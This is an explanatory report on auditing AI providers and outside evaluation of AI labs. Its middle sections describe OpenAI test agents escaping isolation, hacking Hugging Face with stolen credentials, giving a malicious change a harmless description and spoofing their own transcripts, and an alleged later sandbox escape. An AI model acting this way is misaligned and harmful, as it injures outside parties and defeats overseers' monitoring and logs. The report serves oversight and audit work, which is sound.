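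*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for proofs by requiring them for only a small random sample of answers. The provider commits to the full-precision version of its model. While serving customers, it records the scores behind each word and commits to them, so that it cannot change them later. An auditor sends requests as an ordinary user, then asks the provider for proofs. Each proof shows how far the recorded scores were from those of the full-precision model. Ordinary rounding produces small, predictable differences, while a substituted or heavily quantised model produces larger or more scattered ones. The prototype slowed the service by about 1 per cent.

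In the researchers' example, a provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests and the auditor can recognise only 1 per cent of the affected answers. About 3,000 audited requests then give a 95 per cent chance of catching the provider, which is very few for a service that handles billions a day. But the example assumes that honest answers never cause an alarm. If one honest answer in 1,000 did, 3,000 checks would produce about three alarms for an honest provider and six for the dishonest one, and the auditor would struggle to tell the two providers apart.

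IMMACULATE can also detect inflated token counts, which no comparison of answers can reveal. Some providers charge for the tokens a model uses in hidden reasoning, and customers have to trust the count. Inflating the count would not change the answer, but the provider would have to account for the extra tokens in the proof.

The design assumes that a dishonest provider wants to save money, cheats on at least 10 per cent of requests and cannot recognise the auditor. These assumptions are reasonable for a reseller trying to cut costs. They do not cover a company that pays extra to serve an altered model, for example to slant the model's answers on politics, or one that serves a different model to a few chosen customers.

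*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a valid proof ties an answer to the weights the provider committed to, but not to any outside reference model or to a particular amount of computing work. A provider could commit to weights that have the advertised size but do only the work of a much smaller model, and its proofs would still be valid. To rule this out, an auditor has to check that the committed weights are the ones that were evaluated.

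### Why closed models are harder

Anyone with enough computing power can run a reference copy of an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model such as Claude or GPT controls the only reference copy. An outsider can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's API, but has nothing independent to compare the developer's API with. Comparing this month's answers with last month's can show that something changed, but not which model was answering in either month.

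A developer's own service can also be a flawed reference. Mei and colleagues found that the developer of Qwen apparently penalised repeated words on its own endpoint. If their test had not allowed for such penalties, it would have wrongly flagged that endpoint in 27 per cent of audits of short answers.

One solution is to give an auditor the weights so that it can recompute answers independently. This requires a lot of equipment. Wu and colleagues note that the smallest recommended installation for running Kimi K2, an open-weight model, on long inputs has 16 high-end chips. Developers also have good reason to object, because the weights could be stolen from the auditor.

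The weights could instead stay on a machine that neither side can secretly alter, such as a trusted execution environment. The auditor would send it a prompt, a seed and the live service's answer, and the machine would report only how well the answer matched. The auditor would still have to confirm that the machine held the evaluated weights and would have to trust the chip's maker, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design for attestable audits. This looks like the most practical option for a closed model when combined with random selection from ordinary customers' answers. It is unproven at the scale of such models, because Karvonen and colleagues tested only open-weight models with up to 30 billion weights.

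*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for services that show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer. The auditor gets access to each model once, before release, and trains a small addition to it that makes the summaries use certain words more often. The auditor keeps the list of words secret and can later check published summaries for them without access to the live servers. But if the provider generates the answer and the summary separately, the right model could write the summary while a cheaper one writes the answer, and the summary would still pass.

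### Records and permissions

Testing which model an API serves cannot show what the provider does with a conversation afterwards. Even if a checker proves that a nurse's question about paracetamol went to the advertised model, the provider might still have kept her conversation after promising to delete it, or let every engineer on its staff read it. Neither would change the answer she received, so a checker has to examine the logs and access permissions directly.

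## The Hugging Face incident and what outsiders could learn from logs

Outsiders rarely get to examine an AI developer's logs. Three researchers did so at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

In July OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software weakness. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal server, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on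 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that its models were behind it.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. They agreed terms with the company on 29 July and worked on its premises for six days over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

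The agreement listed seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and collaborated, and whether they concealed their actions. It excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended and how well the company was investigating it. OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier trouble during training and later attacks on its own infrastructure.

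OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It stands by those conclusions but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. The report is therefore better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI. Control over publication is also an issue for evaluators who spend longer inside laboratories.

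The investigators relied mainly on the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The board's 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning, often over millions of tokens. The investigators also talked to nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

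For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agents behind only three. OpenAI found six with a more detailed search. It then repeated the test with about 300 attack-related messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

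OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for mentions of the board. Using the enlarged set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author, leaving one untraced. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. That is slightly too confident, because with one miss in 100, the true share of messages that can't be traced to those agents could be up to about 4.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

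Without this test, the investigators would have had to describe the attack from less than a third of the record, selected by the company under investigation. Outside investigators should always insist on running such a test.

### AI agents as analysts

The three investigators could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents searched for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked samples but concede that they had to defer substantially to the agents.

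METR reports several errors that it did not catch for some time. One analyst missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception did not detect that agents had tampered with their own transcripts. A later search designed to find such tampering still missed some cases.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst did not clearly report that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, said the first might have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the change.

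About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the investigators used to analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them. Using a different model would have reduced this risk. Hugging Face did so in its own investigation, after the guardrails of commercial models failed to distinguish its investigators from attackers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. This also kept the stolen credentials in its logs inside the company.

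METR believes that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the work would have been impossible in six days without AI. The investigators could have measured the analysts' reliability by planting known examples of deception in the transcripts and counting how many the analysts found.

The investigators could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or rule out that they had missed subtler tampering. The agreement also kept them from investigating whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

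### Three accounts of the attack

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR published the same day, without having seen OpenAI's report beforehand. Hugging Face had already published a reconstruction from its own records. The reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

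The accounts agree on the main events. The two companies first connected their records on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account. Each company had collected its evidence separately, so these matches are more convincing than either company's account alone.

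The accounts disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked, while OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Hugging Face's investigators also believed the agents were after benchmark materials, and one of them told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face could see what the agents did but not their reasoning, so its records cannot settle the question. OpenAI had the reasoning, but one of its findings fits METR's explanation better. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that believed these tasks were impossible would have had little reason to look for solutions.

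The public reports also differ on smaller points. METR reports that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI gives the number as 14. The reports also changed after release. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that such changes are acceptable if the company dates them and explains why it made them.

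Only OpenAI's report covers what the company knew in advance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an internal server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline and made repairs, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. Staff were able to find the message board from the June records, but the people who saw those records misjudged how serious the activity was.

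### What makes a log usable as evidence

The investigators' difficulties illustrate six properties that a log needs.

The first is coverage, which means the log has to include every system where relevant events occur. The main message board did not contain everything the agents told one another, because they also used other parts of the server and passed files through outside services. METR believes it missed only a small share of their communication.

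The log's timestamps also need to come from synchronised clocks. If two companies' clocks are three minutes apart, an investigator who combines their logs may put an effect before its cause. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent saw the correct time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times in between. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. According to Dubach, Hugging Face dates the first recovered command that the agents ran with full control of an outside machine to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. METR independently places the agents' takeover of such a machine on the same morning.

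A useful log entry must also identify the actor. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the internal server, so a record of that credential could not show which agent had acted. The investigators had to match messages to transcripts instead. At Hugging Face, the agents used real users' credentials. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had recovered more than 17,000 events by the time OpenAI came forward but did not know which model was responsible.

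Retention means keeping records long enough for someone to investigate. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server, and it told METR that this erased all the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI's report says the company preserved the old server's storage. These statements could both be true if the new copy started empty and the old messages survived elsewhere. However, METR saw only the board activity from 26 June to 6 July that appeared in one transcript.

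A log should be stored on a system that the people or agents it records do not control. Agents could delete log files inside their own test environments, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by another route. The message board was less well separated from the agents. They had administrator rights on the machines that ran it by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July.

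Finally, nobody should be able to alter a log entry without being detected. METR saw no agent succeed in editing or deleting messages on the board, but could not rule out that this happened on 19 July. A transparency log like Apple's would have made such changes detectable.

### Why an unaltered log can be incomplete

Protection from alteration applies only to entries that reach the log. Suppose a server handles requests at 9.00, 9.01 and 9.02 but fails to record the second. If the log's software computes a fingerprint of the two entries it received, that fingerprint will match at every later check as long as those entries are unaltered, even though the 9.01 request is missing.

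OpenAI's transcripts had gaps of this kind. An agent's test environment sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased recent activity from both the agent's memory and its transcript. One agent later found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. Nobody could have discovered this gap from the agent's transcript alone, however well the transcript was protected. METR estimates that resets erased 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board.

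An entry can also be false when it is first written. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had arranged for the record to show something other than what happened. In one harmless test, a command should have printed REAL, but the transcript recorded SPOOFTEST. All the cases METR found were small experiments, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. As written, that is hard to reconcile with METR's examples, though OpenAI may mean a different set of logs from the transcripts it gave METR, or that no agent managed to rewrite earlier entries.

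Numbering entries consecutively, as in the disclosure log that Shiina and colleagues designed, makes some gaps visible. But the system has to number each event before anything can lose it, because an event that never receives a number leaves no gap.

### Reconciling the log with other counts

An auditor can test whether a log is complete by comparing it with a count from another source. For example, if a gateway counted 1,000,000 requests in a day and the log holds 998,700, the company should be able to explain the difference of 1,300 requests, or 0.13 per cent.

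The auditor should match individual request numbers as well as totals. A log that lacked 2,000 requests and listed 700 others twice would also fall short by 1,300. With invented figures, the matching might go like this:

| Explanation | Requests | Evidence the auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived just before midnight and appear in the next day's log | 420 | The matching entries in that log |
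| Refused by the gateway because the account had reached its limit | 610 | The gateway's list of refusals, and the rule that such requests are not logged |
| Counted twice by the gateway because the user's software tried again | 190 | Two arrivals with the same request number |
| No explanation | 80 | Not found |

The auditor then looks at where the 80 came from. If they are scattered over many servers and hours, the logging software probably loses an entry now and then. If they all came from one employee's account on one night, they matter far more, even though there are only 80.

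The gateway cannot count requests that bypass it, so the auditor needs other counts as well.

| Independent count | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Paid requests that are missing from the log | Free accounts, staff use and internal tests |
| Network traffic | Requests that reached the model servers by another route, or data sent outside | The exact number of requests, if many share one encrypted connection |
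| Chip hours | Large amounts of work with no log entries | Small gaps, because some requests take much more computing than others |

Suppose the logged requests should have taken 2,000 chip hours, give or take 5 per cent, and the data centre recorded 2,600. Ordinary variation could account for 100 of the extra hours. The company would have to show what the chips did in the other 500, which might have gone to training, testing or unlogged requests. Chip hours could reveal a large test that the company had left out of its logs, but they could never reveal 80 missing requests.

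A count is independent only if it does not come from the log. Billing software that takes its totals from the log will match it even when entries are missing. Records held by another company are better, such as a cloud provider's own figures for traffic and chip hours when a developer rents its servers. Hugging Face's records of the July attack served a similar purpose, because OpenAI did not control them.

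A count at OpenAI's customer gateway would not have helped in July, because the agents were running in the company's research environment. Traffic to the internal server exposed their earlier activity only because it was heavy enough to make the server fail.

### California's suit and the number of incidents

Outsiders cannot make a similar comparison for how often OpenAI's agents have exceeded their limits, because they have no complete list. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK.

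In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent reaching a forbidden website and an agent taking over a server might each count as one case. The totals of 27 and 80 may also rest on different definitions. Reconciling them would require both lists, with the date, affected systems and outcome of each case.

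The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have reported that their own systems broke into places they should not have.

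In one alleged incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, OpenAI was again slow to act on evidence it already had. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

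## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI but could not themselves search its systems. Other outside testers had often seen only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

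In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised such evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By mid-November both companies had made agreements with outside evaluators, but on very different terms.

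### METR's assessment of four companies

METR had already tried assessing several developers at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. It assessed each company's internal use of AI, not one model before release, so that it could repeat the exercise periodically. The process had five steps:

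1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not for approval.

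METR could test the models itself, but it had to take much of the other information on trust. For example, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes as evidence the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. An outsider would need the training records to confirm this, because a finished model does not show how its developer trained it.

The companies could not veto the report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But any company could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because a company with something to hide has the most reason to leave.

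METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that its need for good relations with the companies made it slower to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

### Negotiations over publication

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One of those people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

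Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

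The companies have reasonable grounds for some limits. An evaluator who sees how a developer trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone from working inside two laboratories at the same time. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic argues that some details of its safety work could also help malicious actors.

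The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a developer might find a new way to reward a model during training that makes the model more capable but also makes it start hiding its mistakes. The developer would want to keep the method secret, but an evaluator could not fully explain the risk without describing it. In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

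### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers.

Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

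Infobae reports that Anthropic set four conditions for evaluators of its most advanced models: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. The lowest tier does not meet the last condition. It may be a sensible way to try out a new evaluator, but readers should not treat a report that Anthropic has approved as equivalent to one from METR.

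Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. In September Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, before the two had agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. Accenture has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell Claude to businesses and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. Faculty might still do honest work, but this partnership is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own condition that evaluators be financially independent.

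### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors: whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they occur when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

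Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR plans two assessments, one of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and one of its monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

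Goodfire, which studies the internal calculations of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for this work, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If Goodfire acts for OpenAI and under its control, the work would be a first-party check under ISO/IEC's definitions. It should not count as outside assurance until the terms show otherwise.

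The table compares the three agreements with the clearest public terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems seen | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams see them; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Relevant code, data, training results and intermediate versions of models, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
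| Staff contact | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague in the same field | Employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Pre-approved researchers only, according to Mother Jones |
| Duration | No end date given | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Payment | None | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Conflicts of interest | Unclear | OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure and cooling-off periods | The same protocols; OpenAI also screens the staff for conflicts |
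| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with restrictions on what employees say | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | No appeal body named | OpenAI's protocols cover dispute resolution | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

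Apollo's agreement with OpenAI puts unusual restrictions on publishing what employees say in conversation. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, if an engineer mentions that a training run rewarded a model for hiding errors, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in writing, which the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

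This rule guards against publishing office gossip, but it also lets OpenAI withhold a true statement that Apollo cannot prove by other means. Apollo's right to report the refusal is therefore essential, although readers will not know what OpenAI declined to confirm.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account of any of the agreements. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could then act on evidence that the public cannot see, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance and does not replace an outside regulator.

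The ban on publishing results about internal-only models limits the public value of Transluce's work, because OpenAI's programme is meant to focus on training and internal use. Transluce does not say whether it could publish those results after OpenAI releases a model.

### Serving, logging and access control

Both arrangements mainly concern how models behave and how the companies train them. Customers will learn little from either about which model answered a request or who can read the conversation.

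OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". It offers assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The code might include the router or the software that writes logs, but none of the four assessors has the task of checking how OpenAI routes customers' requests, records them or controls access to them. Transluce's published terms do not mention the production service.

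METR's role at Anthropic is broader, because it covers the company's risks, incidents and practices. That could include how Anthropic serves its models, but Reuters mentions no right to inspect live servers, request logs or permission lists. "Employee-level access" might not include that right, because an employee's access depends on their job. Under the principle of least privilege, a risk assessor should not normally be able to read every permission list or alter the router. METR might have to ask for read-only access to these systems.

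METR could still run some useful checks within the limits on its access. It could look for its own test requests in the logs, try to open a test conversation without permission and, if Anthropic agreed, compare fingerprints of the weights being served with those of the weights that were evaluated. Without customer data, it could not judge the answers that real users receive or read conversations to find out whether the filters had missed something.

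Under OpenAI's arrangement, Apollo will assess a claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To confirm this, Apollo needs records of internal use that include incidents nobody flagged. It should therefore test whether the logs are complete, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation. Otherwise, Apollo might find no attempts only because the relevant records were missing.

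### What the critics object to

Most of the criticism concerns OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

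This rule is probably the arrangement's worst feature. An employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem would have to tell the company about the conversation before describing the problem to an assessor. Internal messages matter for a similar reason, because they can show what employees knew at the time, before anyone prepared an account for an assessor. OpenAI has grounds to protect private messages and unrelated business plans, but it could let assessors search selected channels or request messages about a particular incident.

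OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to talk to other employees and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Employees also have to consider how OpenAI has treated people who spoke to outsiders. In April 2024 the company dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said that managers had held against him a security memo he had sent to board members. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal. It is unclear from the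 public evidence who is right, but either account could make an employee reluctant to speak to an assessor without permission.

Mother Jones argues that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what assessors investigate or sets different terms for each of them. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Its objection is sound where OpenAI controls the choice of staff and evidence, but assessors need different access for different tasks. An assessor reviewing test results does not need access to the same systems as one studying a training run.

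In September, Apollo said that meaningful outside testing required access equivalent to an employee's, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources. But seven weeks later, Apollo accepted access at OpenAI that was limited to agreed claims and models, in what it calls a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would threaten security or would reveal intellectual property.

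Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs criticized Anthropic's arrangement too, saying in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established practice. Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic at the company's invitation.

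Apollo's six-person team can still do much more than the Hugging Face investigators could. It will have roughly 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three researchers who visited OpenAI in the summer. That is enough time to investigate a few claims thoroughly if the team can choose its evidence, but far too little to examine everything the company does.

### How independent the evaluators are

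Both arrangements most closely resemble IEEE's integrated verification, which has only conditional technical independence. METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's hardware and tools, and faults in these could affect their findings. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on ways to prevent scheming, so it may now have to assess training methods it helped to study. Transluce can use some of its own tests, which reduces the risk of repeating OpenAI's mistakes.

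The two arrangements differ most in managerial independence. METR can talk to Anthropic's employees fairly freely and publish without approval, whereas OpenAI controls more of what its assessors can investigate and whom they can meet. Transluce's staff also need OpenAI's approval before they start. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the selected training run and agreed access. Anthropic's arrangement clearly gives more independence, but only to METR. Both developers chose their own evaluators, and no outside party has announced a power to keep them there if the relationship breaks down.

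METR and Transluce are more financially independent than the auditors who sell SOC 2 reports, because they take no payment from the developers for this work. Donors support METR. But the evaluators still need access that only the developers can provide. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's admissions about its spring report support her point, since METR softened its work to preserve relationships even though it was not paid.

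A developer could reduce this dependence by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and agreeing to let an outside body settle disputes. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. However, an auditor hired by the developer would face the same problem.

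### Reports published by early December 2026

Since the October announcement, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The first, on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the second, on 5 November, covered the risks of automating AI research. Neither subject includes the routing, logging or access controls of the service Anthropic provides to customers.

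NPR reports that METR's findings about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work alarmed some researchers and prompted calls for regulation. METR published findings with these consequences, which is modest evidence that it really is free to publish.

Readers still cannot check all of METR's evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February report, METR had no specific redactions to comment on. But the report relied substantially on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave these out. Even an accurate statement about redactions can therefore give readers little idea of how much evidence they are missing.

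On 22 October METR also published a study of OpenAI's internal monitoring, based on work done before the November agreements. Apollo plans two reports from its pilot, the first on training and the second on tests, internal use and detectability. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027. It intends to do a fuller assessment after that, early in the year, but it and OpenAI have not yet settled the terms.

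## Audit laws and proposed assurance levels

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access voluntarily, but a law can make such access mandatory. By December 2026, Illinois had passed a law requiring yearly audits of the largest AI developers, California had passed two laws about auditors, and the European Commission could evaluate general-purpose models on its own authority. None of these rules mentions how a chatbot service routes requests or what it logs, so whether outsiders have a right to check these things depends on how auditors and regulators interpret broader duties.

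### Illinois's yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, and only five legislators voted against it.

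From 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Every year, an independent auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the act and assess the developer's internal controls.

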